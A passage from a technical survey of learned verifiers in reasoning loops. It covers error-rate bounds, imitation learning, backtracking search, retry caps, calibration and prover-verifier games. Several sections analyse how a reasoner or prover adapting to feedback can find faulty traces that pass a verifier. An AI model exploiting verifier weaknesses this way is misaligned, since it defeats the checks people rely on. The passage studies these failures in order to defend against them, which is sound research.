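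### From mistake bounds to error rates

Suppose the online learner makes at most M_s false acceptances and at most M_c false rejections on any sequence. The developer chooses a total error ε, and the procedure divides it in proportion to the two bounds:

ε_s = ε·M_s/(M_s + M_c) and ε_c = ε·M_c/(M_s + M_c).

Balcan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training, the finished loop

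- returns a faulty trace on at most a share ε_s of problems from D, and
- returns "I don't know" on at most a share (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

The second limit has four terms, one for each way to end up without an answer. The reasoner may not be α-good on the problem (1 − γ), the verifier may have rejected correct steps (ε_c), the verifier may have accepted a faulty step that has no correct continuation (ε_s), or the reasoner may have failed in all its tries by chance (δ).

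With bounds of 1 and 70 and an ε of 0.071, ε_s is 0.001 and ε_c is 0.07. If the reasoner is α-good on 90% of problems and δ is 0.05, the loop returns a faulty trace on at most 0.1% of problems and "I don't know" on at most 22.1%. So at least 77.9% of problems get an answer, and at most about 0.13% of those answers are wrong. If the learner never accepts a faulty trace, like the cautious learner in the puzzle, M_s is 0 and the limit on wrong answers is also 0.

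The proof counts the verifier's mistakes over 8((M_s + M_c)/ε + ln(2/δ)) training problems, which is about 8,030 here. A version of the verifier is poor here if its false acceptance rate is above 0.05% of problems or its false rejection rate is above 3.5%, which are half the targets. If every version used in training was poor, versions sharing one of these two faults must have handled at least half of the problems. In 4,015 problems, we would expect more than 2 false acceptances if they shared the first fault, or more than 140 false rejections if they shared the second. But the learner can make at most 1 false acceptance and 70 false rejections. So at least one version was probably not poor, and the tests on fresh problems will identify a version that meets the targets.

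The margin is small when M_s is only 1, because a count with an average of 2 is 0 or 1 about 40% of the time. For 95% confidence, a developer would need about three times as many training problems, or 24,000. The theorem's full formula allows for this but leaves out constant factors.

The number of problems doesn't depend on α or on the length of the traces. A problem counts as one failure at most, however many verdicts went into it. The accuracy needed per verdict does depend on them. At α = 0.2, a solved 20-step problem involves about 80 faulty proposals on average. Keeping wrong answers to 0.1% of problems then means accepting no more than about 1 in 80,000 faulty proposals, if the errors are independent. (The verifier in the section on repeated tries accepted 1 in 50.)

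The developer's choice of soundness budget now has direct consequences for the finished loop. The bounds of 1 and 70 could come from a verifier class with two groups of items, like one in the previous section. There are 100 items of which 30 are faulty, and another 1,000 of which one is faulty. With 80,000 training problems, and ignoring the small logarithmic term, each error rate is the mistake bound divided by 10,000:

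| How the learner treats doubtful items | False acceptances, at most | False rejections, at most | ε_s | ε_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 0 | 1,069 | 0 | 10.7% |
| Rejects them in the small group only | 1 | 70 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Accepts all of them | 31 | 0 | 0.31% | 0 |

The limit on wrong answers comes from the tests on fresh problems, which are a stricter form of the test described in the section on feedback, where an oracle checks the output of the whole loop. The mistake bound ensures that some version will pass. So if the reasoner is weaker than α, or if H contains no perfect verifier, the procedure may report failure or produce a loop that mostly returns "I don't know". But a version that does well in a large enough test still has a low rate of wrong answers.

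### Imitating an expert

In a simpler method, an expert could stand in for the verifier and give the correct verdict on each proposal while the developer records the transcripts. The verifier would then learn from them in a single round of training, without ever taking part in the loop.

This is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert who makes a sequence of decisions, such as steering a car. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert faced. For a verifier, the situation is the problem and the record so far, and the action is YES or NO.

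Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain the weakness of cloning in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Over T steps, its chance of erring at least once is up to about Tε. After the first error, it may be in situations that the expert never met and its training didn't cover, so it may err on every remaining step. The expected number of errors can therefore be as high as T²ε. With 20 steps and an ε of 0.001, that is 0.4 errors per run, compared with 0.02 if errors didn't lead to further errors.

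Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first learner on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new learner on all the data so far, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the learner that does best on a validation test.

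After enough rounds, at least one of the learners does nearly as well in the situations it causes as the best fixed policy in its class does on all the data. The gap between its total loss and the expert's then grows with uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is now its error rate in its own situations and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small when mistakes are easy to recover from, but it can be as large as T when a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, and then the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering in a racing game and on playing Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

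The training procedure in *Verify to Amplify* has the same outline as DAgger: act, get labels for the resulting situations, update, validate and keep the best version. DAgger's guarantee doesn't require a perfect policy, because it is relative to the best available one. But DAgger tracks a single loss, whereas a verifier makes two kinds of mistake that do different amounts of harm.

### Does the verifier have to take part?

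Later work weakens the case for interaction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the factor of T² isn't inherent in learning from an expert's runs. It analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is lower when the learner gives the expert's actions higher probability. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same policy at every step, the factor is at most linear in the length of the run. Without further assumptions about the policy class, no interactive method can do better. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy did not fall further behind the expert as runs got longer.

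Their analysis measures accuracy over entire runs instead of single steps. A learner that matches the expert throughout a run stays on the expert's path and so never encounters an unfamiliar situation. The same reasoning applies to verifiers. If a learned verifier gives the same verdicts as a perfect one throughout a run, the reasoner makes the same proposals and the loop returns the same result.

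Balcan and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for verifiers that learn only from expert transcripts. If an online learner makes at most M mistakes of either kind, then on the order of (M + log(1/δ))/ε transcripts, plus a similar or somewhat smaller number for validation, are enough for the learned verifier to reproduce the expert's transcript on all but a fraction ε of problems. The loop then fails to return a correct trace on at most a fraction ε + (1 − γ) + δ of problems. The δ in this sum is again the allowance for running out of tries.

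So the right fixed training distribution can be enough. In the four-state puzzle, expert transcripts would include the shortcut from A to G, because the reasoner often proposes it and the expert rejects it.

However, this guarantee covers only the total failure rate. If the limit is 7%, the loop's failures could all be "I don't know" answers or all be faulty traces. The interactive procedure limited the two separately, to 7% and 0.1% in the earlier example.

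### What expert transcripts leave out

Balcan and colleagues prove that this loss of control is unavoidable in general. Their construction uses the class with two groups of items. The small group has n items, a fixed share β of which are faulty, and the large group has one faulty item. Each trace is one item long.

In this example, the small group has 100 items, 30 of them faulty, and the large group has 80,000. The learner gets m = 10,000 expert transcripts. The reasoner normally proposes an item from the small group with probability n/(8m), which is 1 in 800, and otherwise one from the large group. If the verifier ever rejects a correct item, the reasoner enters a failure mode for the rest of the problem, in which it proposes the large group's faulty item half the time and behaves normally the other half. Even then, its chance of proposing a correct item is well above 1/4, so it is a good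 reasoner by the definition above.

An expert never rejects a correct item, so the failure mode never appears in the transcripts. They contain only about 12 or 13 proposals from the small group, which leaves most of its items without a label. They also cover at most an eighth of the large group, so there is at least a 7 in 8 chance that they don't include its faulty item. The learner must still give some verdict on the items it has no labels for, and there are three cases:

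- **It rejects more than half of the unlabeled items in the large group.** Almost all of these are correct, so it makes a false rejection on at least a quarter of problems.
- **It accepts most of those, and at least half of the unlabeled items in the small group.** Some of the small-group items are faulty, and it accepts them. If it accepts every unlabeled item, this happens on about 1 problem in 3,000.
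- **It accepts most of the large group's unlabeled items but rejects most of the small group's.** Many of the small-group items are correct, and rejecting one sends the reasoner into failure mode. The reasoner then proposes the large group's faulty item half the time, and the verifier is likely to accept it. If the verifier rejects every unlabeled small-group item and accepts every unlabeled large-group one, this happens on about 1 problem in 2,600.

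In the third case, rejecting doubtful items in the small group doesn't lower the rate of wrong answers, because the false rejection leads to a false acceptance. Rejecting them would be the cautious choice if the reasoner simply tried again as before.

A verifier that trains in the loop gets the missing example. For instance, the learner with a budget of one false acceptance rejects doubtful items in the small group and accepts them in the large one. Over 10,000 training problems, it wrongly rejects a small-group item about nine times, and each time there is an even chance that the reasoner's next proposal is the large group's faulty item. The first time that item is proposed, the learner accepts it, the oracle corrects the mistake, and the learner makes no more false acceptances. The chance of this happening during training is about 99%.

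More generally, the theorem shows that for m at least n and a large group of at least 8m items, any verifier trained on m expert transcripts has either a false rejection rate of at least 3/64, about 4.7%, or a false acceptance rate of at least c·n/m, where c depends only on β. This holds even if the learner makes random choices or outputs a verifier from outside H.

Cloning needs a number of transcripts that grows as n/ε_s to keep the false acceptance rate at ε_s without a large false rejection rate. Interactive training needs about 1/ε_s + n/ε_c problems, up to logarithmic factors. If the developer lets ε_c be n times as large as ε_s, this is about 2/ε_s, so cloning needs more data by a factor proportional to n.

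The result is about growth, and it is weak for small classes. With 30% of the small group faulty, c is only about 0.001, so for n = 100 and ε_s = 0.001 the theorem rules out only training sets of up to about 100 transcripts, far fewer than the interactive procedure uses. The proof also relies on a reasoner built for the purpose, whose behaviour changes only after a wrong rejection, even though it cannot directly detect that the rejection was wrong. A real reasoner might behave similarly if it falls back on a worse idea when its best one is rejected, but the proof doesn't establish how common this is.

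Interaction doesn't reduce the total number of failures either. Balcan and colleagues describe a second construction with n rare problems, each with a doubtful first step. If a problem wasn't in the training data, the verifier has to guess whether that step is correct. Accepting it may lead to a wrong answer, but if the verifier rejects a correct step, the reasoner proposes only faulty steps from then on, and the loop gives a wrong answer or none. After m training problems, the loop fails in one of these ways at a rate of at least order n/m, whatever the training method. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' result that interaction can't, in general, improve the overall error. Interaction can, however, turn most of the wrong answers into "I don't know".

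### How realistic the assumptions are

*Verify to Amplify* is theoretical and doesn't measure α for any real model. The definition is demanding because α is a minimum over all the correct prefixes the reasoner might produce, so one hard step determines its value. Suppose 19 steps of a proof are routine and the other needs an idea that the reasoner has once in 10,000 tries. Then α is 0.0001, and the limit becomes about 60,000 tries per position. At the hard step, the verifier would typically have to reject about 10,000 faulty proposals before a correct one appeared. To keep wrong answers to 0.1% of problems, it could accept only about 1 in 10 million faulty proposals.

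Overestimating α mostly reduces the number of problems the loop answers. If a developer sets the limit at 30 tries but the true α is 0.05 at every step, all 30 tries at a given position fail about 21% of the time. Even with a perfect verifier, the loop then completes a 20-step trace on fewer than 1% of problems. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether the theory can use chances that vary from step to step instead of a single minimum.

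The definition also changes what the oracle has to check. If every correct prefix has a correct next step with probability at least α, then every correct prefix can lead to a complete solution. This fails under the purely local standard in the first section, because a reasoner could use up all its steps restating the equation. Balcan and colleagues therefore suggest applying the theorem where the oracle checks for progress as well as validity, as a teacher does when marking homework. Progress is harder to judge, because the oracle has to predict whether a solution is still reachable.

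Labels are likely to be the main expense. The procedure as written has the oracle label every proposal, which at α = 0.2 takes about 100 labels for a solved problem and up to 600 for any problem. If all 24,000 training problems are solved, the total is roughly 2.4 million labels, three times the number that Lightman and colleagues released. But the labels on rejected steps matter only when the loop runs out of tries. For a completed trace, the oracle needs to check only the 20 accepted steps, which cuts the total to 480,000 plus the labels for any unsolved problems.

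Testing adds to this. The learner in the example can make up to 71 mistakes, so there may be 72 versions, and each produces its own traces. The developer could start with the latest version and stop at the first that passes, but confirming a rate of 0.1% still takes thousands of fresh problems, which is not feasible for research mathematics. The procedure also has little point if labels are very easy to get, because the developer could then keep using the oracle after training. It fits best when the developer can get enough labels for training but not for every later use.

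Instead of asking a live expert, we can sometimes look up each proposal in a complete list of gold traces, as in the section on trustable verifiers. Labeling then takes almost no effort, but the reasoner's α becomes its chance of writing a step that appears in a gold trace. For free text, that chance may be tiny even if the reasoner is good at the subject.

The guarantee holds only for problems from D, a limitation that Balcan and colleagues already noted for their trustable verifiers. Unlike the trustable guarantee, it also covers only the reasoner used in testing, so the developer would have to test the loop again after any change to the reasoner. About 3,000 fresh problems with no faulty traces would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of wrong answers is at most 0.1%.

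Finally, the theorem covers a reasoner that retries its current step but not one that backtracks to earlier steps, because the loop in the theorem never reopens an accepted step. Suppose a reasoner is planning a trip and books a hotel that meets every rule but leaves too little money for the flight home. A person would cancel the hotel, but the loop can only keep proposing flights until it runs out of tries, unless the oracle had already labeled the booking as faulty and the verifier had learned to reject it.

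A developer could train and test a backtracking loop in much the same way, and tests on fresh problems would still limit its wrong answers. But there is no proof yet that such a loop finds a correct trace within a reasonable number of tries. Balcan and colleagues list limited backtracking among their open questions, while other researchers have studied how to backtrack with a fixed, imperfect verifier.

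## Changing how rejected steps are retried

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) proves that letting a search undo accepted steps keeps small verifier errors from building up over a long trace, without changing the verifier.

Their verifier estimates the value of a prefix, which is the chance that the reasoner, writing on from there, ends with a correct trace, rather than judging single steps as valid or faulty. They also have a different aim, which is to sample from the reasoner's own distribution over correct traces. If the reasoner writes one correct trace twice as often as another, the search should also return it twice as often. With exact values, the sampler can do this simply by picking each next step with probability proportional to the reasoner's chance of writing it times the value of the longer prefix.

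### How small errors build up

In the first example, a trace is a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, which the reasoner picks at random. A trace is correct if it contains no *c*. Suppose the verifier's score is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in *a* and exact for all others. The sampler then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. This hardly matters over 20 letters, but over 10,000 the expected number of *a*'s is 5,238 instead of 5,000. Chance variation is only about 50 either way, so the distribution of the sampler's traces barely overlaps with the target distribution.

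None of these traces contains a c, however, so they are all correct. A developer who only wants some correct trace loses nothing.

In the second example, the scores arrive one step late, so the score of a prefix doesn't depend on its last step. The scores therefore don't help the sampler choose that step, and it does no better than the reasoner alone. The late score shows whether the previous step was a mistake, but only a search that can undo a step can use this.

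### A walk that can go back

Their algorithm, VGB, moves at random among prefixes. Half the time it stays where it is, a technical device that helps the walk settle down. Otherwise it either removes the last step or adds a new one, with these weights:

- **Removing the last step** has a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
- **Adding a particular step** has a weight equal to the reasoner's probability of writing that step, times the score of the longer prefix.

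With exact values, the weights for adding a step sum to the value of the current prefix, which is also the weight for going back, so the walk is equally likely to go back or forward. If the verifier has overrated a prefix, its low-scoring continuations make the walk more likely to go back. For example, if a prefix scores 0.5 and its continuations average 0.1, the walk goes back with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

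We can see why errors don't build up by assigning each link between a prefix and its extension a strength, equal to the reasoner's probability of writing the longer prefix from scratch times the longer prefix's score. The walk follows links in proportion to their strength, so in the long run it visits each trace, partial or finished, in proportion to the total strength of its links. A finished trace has only one link, so how often the walk visits it, relative to other finished traces, depends only on its own probability and score. Errors in the scores of partial traces affect only how long the walk takes to settle into these frequencies.

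The main theorem assumes that every finished trace has an exact score and every partial trace has a score within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. If traces have H steps, a walk of about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, produces finished traces with almost exactly the target distribution. A walk may stop at an unfinished trace, and repeating it until it ends on a finished one takes about H³ moves in total. A known modification reduces this to H². Redrawing whole traces instead can take a number of tries that grows exponentially with H.

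### What the walk needs from the verifier

The condition on partial traces is hard to meet, because a verifier violates it by giving any positive score to a prefix that has no correct continuation, or a score of zero to a prefix that has one.

A second theorem requires only average accuracy and no exact check at the end, but its guarantee is weaker. The ratio of score to value, and its inverse, must each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes from the target distribution. Except for traces that make up a share δ of the target distribution, the walk then returns each trace with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. With H = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is 1/38,400. The walk can still return correct traces, but picking them out from its other output takes a reliable final check.

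It matters that the verifier's error is averaged over the target distribution rather than the reasoner's ordinary output. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a task of 40 steps, each a 0 or a 1. The first 20 must all be 0, and the last 20 should match a hidden code. The verifier is exact on the first half, but its scores on the second half contain no information about the code. The reasoner starts with 20 zeros only about once in a million traces, so the verifier's average error on the reasoner's own traces is also about one in a million. Yet the target distribution puts at least half its weight on the trace with the code. Without an exact final check, no search method can guarantee a chance much better than one in a million of finding the code, whatever the code is. As with simple verifiers, the search ends up among traces that barely count toward the average error.

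### What the experiments found

One experiment reproduces the late scores. Traces consist of blocks of four bits. The reasoner picks the first three at random, and the fourth is 0 if they contain an even number of 1s and 1 otherwise. A trace is correct if the fourth bit of every block is 0. The third bit therefore decides whether a block fails, but neural networks are slow to learn such rules, so for much of training the scores reflect a mistake only at the fourth bit. A sampler that can't go back then gets a block right about half the time, and ten blocks in a row about once in a thousand attempts. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found correct traces faster than such a sampler, and the difference grew with trace length.

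When a small language model generated strings of balanced brackets, VGB reached combinations of accuracy and diversity that two common block-by-block methods did not match with a similar number of queries. When a larger model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's test cases had lengths closer to the target distribution, but the variety of the test cases and the types of object in them were about the same as without backtracking.

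The main tradeoff for these gains is extra computation. The tasks are also much simpler than mathematical proofs, and in most of them a program checked the finished output exactly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about loops in which a learned verifier makes the final decision.

### A target distribution or any passing trace

Retrying each step until it passes doesn't produce the target distribution, even with a perfect verifier. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this with strings of random bits that must contain at least one 0. Seven three-bit strings are valid, and each should come up one time in seven. The verifier accepts any first two bits, because a 0 can still follow. After 11, it accepts only a 0. Retrying therefore returns 110 a quarter of the time and each of the other six strings an eighth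 of the time.

This hardly matters for a proof, since any correct one will do. With an imperfect verifier, a target distribution has another advantage, because it limits how strongly the search can favour traces that pass by mistake. Suppose a learned verifier also judges the finished traces in VGB, scoring 1 for YES and 0 for NO, and the reasoner's proposals depend only on the current prefix. By the argument about links, the walk settles on the reasoner's own distribution restricted to the traces that pass. Independent redrawing gives exactly the same distribution, so the acceptance formula still applies. In the earlier example with p = 0.01, 68% of the returned traces would be wrong.

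So this kind of backtracking removes the distribution shift caused by feedback but leaves the effect of selection unchanged. Its main drawback is extra computation rather than lost answers.

### How many queries a search needs

Botta and colleagues count how many times a search calls the reasoner. Suppose only one string of D bits is valid and the reasoner picks bits at random. Redrawing whole strings until one is valid takes D·2ᴰ calls on average. Retrying one bit at a time with a perfect verifier takes an average of 2D calls, plus one verifier query per call. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

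The perfect verifier determines whether a prefix can still lead to a valid string, not only whether the last step is valid. Such a verifier can be infeasible to build. It would make it possible to solve the knapsack problem, which asks for numbers from a list that add up to a given total, with two queries per item. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve that problem in general.

One proposed method for trained verifiers uses a simple form of backtracking. When the verifier rejects a prefix, the method erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the reasoner's most probable choices, and continues. After a fixed number of backtracks, it finishes without further checks, so it never returns "I don't know".

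They tested this on bracket strings, starting from prefixes where the model had previously gone wrong. Ordinary sampling completed 33% of them correctly. Forcing one backtrack of a single token raised this to 37%, and forcing one of eight tokens raised it to 79%. The cause of a mistake often lay further back, in an unusual prefix. The rate reached 92% when a trained verifier triggered up to four backtracks of six tokens each. Rewriting with the most probable tokens also keeps the trace close to what the reasoner normally writes, which helps limit distribution shift.

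When CodeLlama wrote test cases, a more realistic task, the share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. That gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. The share with a perfect verifier was 71.9%, so the reasoner was probably the bottleneck. Backtracking more often didn't help. Raising the backtracking limit from four to ten gave 69.2%, and backtracking on weaker evidence of a mistake gave 67.6%.

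### Fewer tries, or stricter ones

A cap on tries is the simplest defence. If each of k tries has a chance of at most f of being a faulty trace that passes, then by the same union bound as before

Pr[any false acceptance in k tries] ≤ kf.

To keep this below η, f must be at most η/k. For independent tries, the exact requirement is f ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^(1/k), which is only slightly looser. The table shows the limits on f for η = 0.05. The last column gives how many faulty traces the verifier would have to reject without a mistake to establish the whole-trace rate with 95% confidence.

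| Tries allowed | f for whole traces | f per step, with that many tries at each of 20 steps | Faulty traces to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | about 60 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.125% | about 120 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.025% | about 600 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.0025% | about 6,000 |

The reasoner can therefore have only two tries against a verifier with f = 0.02. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct traces and the reasoner is right half the time, the loop still returns a correct trace on 72% of runs, compared with 98% without a cap. If the reasoner is right 1% of the time, the cap lowers the figure from 32% to 1.9%. The cap reduces success most on the hard problems that retrying was meant to solve.

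A cap on retries limits selection but does less to address distribution shift, because the bound assumes that f does not rise from one try to the next, and feedback can raise it.

Instead of stopping, the loop can become stricter. Suppose the verifier's threshold on try i allows a false acceptance rate of

fᵢ = η/(i(i + 1)).

These rates add up to at most η however long the loop runs, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and the sum telescopes. For illustration, suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and with a mean of 0 for faulty traces and 3 for correct ones. With η = 0.05, the verifier accepts 85% of correct traces on the first try, 38% on the tenth and 8% on the hundredth. A fixed threshold that keeps the total within η over 100 tries would accept 39% of correct traces on every try. The rising threshold is better when the reasoner usually succeeds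 early, and worse on problems that need many tries.

The number of labeled faulty traces also limits how far the threshold can rise. A common way to set the threshold is to compare a new score with the scores of n labeled faulty traces. This gives a measure of evidence called a conformal p-value. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which analyzes guarantees for reasoning verifiers, notes that this value is always a multiple of 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 faulty traces, it can't go below 1/1,001. The schedule above requires a smaller p-value than that from the seventh try on, so the loop would have to reject everything after six tries.

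*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) bounds the chance that the first accepted answer is false, even when the reasoner adapts to its earlier failures. It uses e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 on faulty traces. By Markov's inequality, a faulty trace has an e-value of 1/η or more with probability at most η. Under the schedule above, the verifier accepts try i only if its e-value is at least i(i + 1)/η, which is 40 on the first try and 2,200 on the tenth. The union bound again limits the total probability to η, however the tries depend on each other. But the guarantee requires the average to stay at or below 1 on the faulty traces that the reasoner submits in the loop. An e-value fitted only to traces from D may not meet that condition when the submitted traces shift away from D.

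### Telling the reasoner less

A developer can also hide the verdicts from the reasoner. The loop discards a rejected step, and the reasoner draws again without knowing about the rejection. With the verdicts hidden, a reasoner that always follows D would never return the shortcut in the four-state puzzle. The reasoner that used its rejections returned it in a quarter of all runs.

Hiding step verdicts from the reasoner reduces distribution shift but does nothing about selection. It also means the reasoner may repeat its mistakes until it runs out of tries. Still, hiding verdicts sacrifices much less efficiency than doing without them, since the loop can still use them to decide which steps to keep. In Botta and colleagues' example, giving up step verdicts entirely raises the number of calls from 40 to 21 million.

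Some evidence suggests that revising a solution in response to feedback can do more harm than drawing a new one. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that revised every solution in every round, even those that had passed. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds, but fell to 12% by round six after they deliberately introduced a mismatched prompt. Accuracy stayed between 47% and 85% when they drew new solutions independently with the same budget. In a larger stress test, revision turned a correct solution into a wrong one at some point on 55% of problems, and the verifier accepted 24% of these harmful revisions by majority vote. An ordinary retry loop would probably do less damage because it doesn't revise solutions that have passed.

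Their remedy is a rule for when to stop. Let b be the probability that the current solution is correct, r the chance that a revision fixes a wrong solution, and d the chance that it spoils a correct one. One more revision changes the probability of being correct by

(1 − b)r − bd,

which is positive only if b is below r/(r + d). In their measurements this cut-off ranged from 0.29 to 0.95. A solution that is 60% likely to be correct is therefore worth revising in one setting and better left alone in another.

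In the stress test, 11.6% of solutions were correct after five rounds of revision, compared with 70.0% with no revision and 72.2% with the stopping rule. The rule depends on estimates of the verifier's error rates. Those estimates failed when the verifier could barely distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and accuracy fell to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% without revision. For such cases, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the current solution unless a new one gets at least five more of the verifier's eight votes, which restored accuracy to 79.3%. Where revision helped, this requirement lost about half of the benefit, with accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for always revising and 74.0% for never revising.

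### A second verifier for the final check

A second verifier can check the trace that the loop returns. If it outputs NO, the developer gets "I don't know" and the reasoner gets no feedback. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a reasoner is right 1% of the time, each verifier accepts 2% of faulty traces and 95% of correct ones, and the loop has no limit on tries. In the rows with shared faults, the second verifier accepts half of the faulty traces that passed the first.

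| Use of the second verifier | Correct trace | Faulty trace | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Final check, independent errors | 30.8% | 1.4% | 67.8% |
| Final check, shared faults | 30.8% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Inside the loop, independent errors | 95.8% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Inside the loop, shared faults | 47.7% | 52.3% | 0% |

A final check whose errors are independent of the first verifier's removes almost all the faulty traces and only a twentieth of the correct ones. The check loses most of this benefit if the two verifiers share faults, and shared faults were common among the judges that Iyengar compared. The second verifier should therefore work differently from the first. Checking a program's style may help a little, because Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the tests followed naming, commenting and length guidelines less well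 than correct ones.

In the table, putting the second verifier inside the loop gives many more correct answers because the loop keeps trying after a NO. But the table's figures are based on independent redraws. A reasoner that responds to feedback can search for traces that pass both verifiers, which leaves no independent check. Keeping the second verifier outside the loop protects against this kind of distribution shift and also reduces the harm from selection, but a rejected problem then gets no further tries.

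### Calibrating the whole loop

The remaining option is to run the complete loop on fresh problems, check its answers with an oracle, and choose the settings based on the results. The checked answers reflect both selection and distribution shift, because they come from the loop itself. The earlier figure of 300 fresh problems for an error rate of 1% holds for settings fixed in advance. If a developer tries 20 thresholds and keeps one that shows no faults, the union bound over the thresholds raises that number to about 600.

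Some faults will usually show up, and certification then takes more data. *Certified by Abstention* calculates that certifying an error rate of 10% takes about 195 accepted traces if the observed rate is 5%, or around 85 if the threshold is fixed beforehand. Only accepted traces count, so a loop that answers a fifth of its problems would need nearly 1,000 problems to supply 195.

A calibration method can also meet its guarantee by rarely accepting anything. *Certified by Abstention* gives an extreme example, a procedure that ignores the data and accepts all traces 5% of the time and none otherwise. It satisfies the promise "with 95% confidence, the error rate is below the target", but when it accepts traces, its error rate can be far above the target. An average that counts empty results as error-free hides this. Developers should therefore also report how often the method accepts anything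 and how often it is wrong when it does.

Scores also need to be calibrated after selection, because a score that gives the right probability for a single random trace tends to be too high for the highest-scoring of many. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a verifier that scores all the candidates together and stops once the best score passes a threshold. In its tests, the top candidate's score was a good estimate of its chance of being correct. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the system still returns the highest-scoring one, so a developer worried about false acceptances would have to make it return "I don't know" instead.

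Other methods limit how many correct answers the loop loses. *E-valuator* (2025) monitors a software agent's run and repeatedly tests whether it will fail, while keeping the share of successful runs that it wrongly flags below a chosen level. Recalibrating the verifier's scores in the usual way and applying a fixed threshold did not achieve this, partly because repeated checks give more chances for a false alarm. *E-valuator* doesn't limit false acceptances. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses a small set of labeled samples to choose the number of tries, the models and the verifier's strictness. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. But SPLIT counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so it suits developers for whom a false acceptance is no more harmful than no answer.

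A calibrated loop stays reliable only while the problems and the reasoner stay the same. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a threshold that keeps adjusting during use, with a guarantee that holds at every moment. The method needs a trusted check of the answers, including those the system withheld. Without labels for the withheld answers, the system can't detect that a more permissive threshold would have been safe, so it keeps abstaining. Checking a random tenth of all rounds keeps the guarantee valid but can make the expected wait for a better threshold up to ten times as long.

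## Verifiers trained against provers, and formal proof checkers

Capping retries, hiding verdicts and calibrating the loop don't correct the verifier's faults. A developer can try to correct them by training the verifier against a reasoner that is rewarded when a wrong answer passes. Alternatively, the developer can replace the learned verifier with a program that checks formal proofs the reasoner writes.

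Both approaches draw on interactive proofs, a 1980s idea from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover (here, the reasoner) tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition. For every true claim, the verifier must accept the intended prover's case with probability at least 1 − ε_c. For every false claim, it must reject with probability at least 1 − ε_s, no matter which prover it faces. The error rates ε_c and ε_s must add up to less than 1.

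*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines whether the guarantees in earlier work limit false acceptance for every prover strategy or only the average error over a distribution of tasks. A retry loop needs a limit that holds for every strategy.

Even then, ε_s applies to a single conversation. A prover that can start again N times may get a false claim accepted with probability up to Nε_s. The classical remedy is to hold k separate conversations, with fresh random choices each time, and accept the claim only if all of them succeed. This lowers the error to ε_sᵏ. With ε_s = 1/2 and k = 40, the error is about one in a trillion, and a million retries raise it to only about one in a million. Repetition works because the errors come from the verifier's random choices. It doesn't help if a learned verifier always permits the shortcut from A to G, since the same error recurs in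 every conversation.

### Who commits first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, in a game. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier says yes. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

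Whether training a verifier against a prover produces a sound verifier depends on the order of play. If the prover commits to a strategy first, it does best to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information to answer no when that is correct. If both commit at once, they can get stuck in a state where the verifier ignores every message and the prover has no reason to send useful ones. A verifier that sees the problem before it commits can choose the right answer without any method of checking.

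For the game to work, the verifier must commit to a strategy before the problem arrives. It chooses that strategy anticipating the prover's best response, which the prover plays once the problem is known. Anil and colleagues prove that, in this order, the two sides are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. A retry loop follows the same order: the developer freezes the verifier, a problem arrives, and the reasoner looks for something that passes.

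One of their experiments used small images containing a coloured plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of each image, and the prover's message indicated where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and used a strong optimiser to find the most convincing message for each image. The verifier's specificity, the share of false claims it rejects, was still 0.99. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a specificity of 0.

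Training accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because a verifier can score well by learning patterns specific to the prover it trains with, and those patterns disappear when the prover changes. The test therefore gave the prover's side extra resources after the verifier had stopped learning.

### Why an equilibrium is sound

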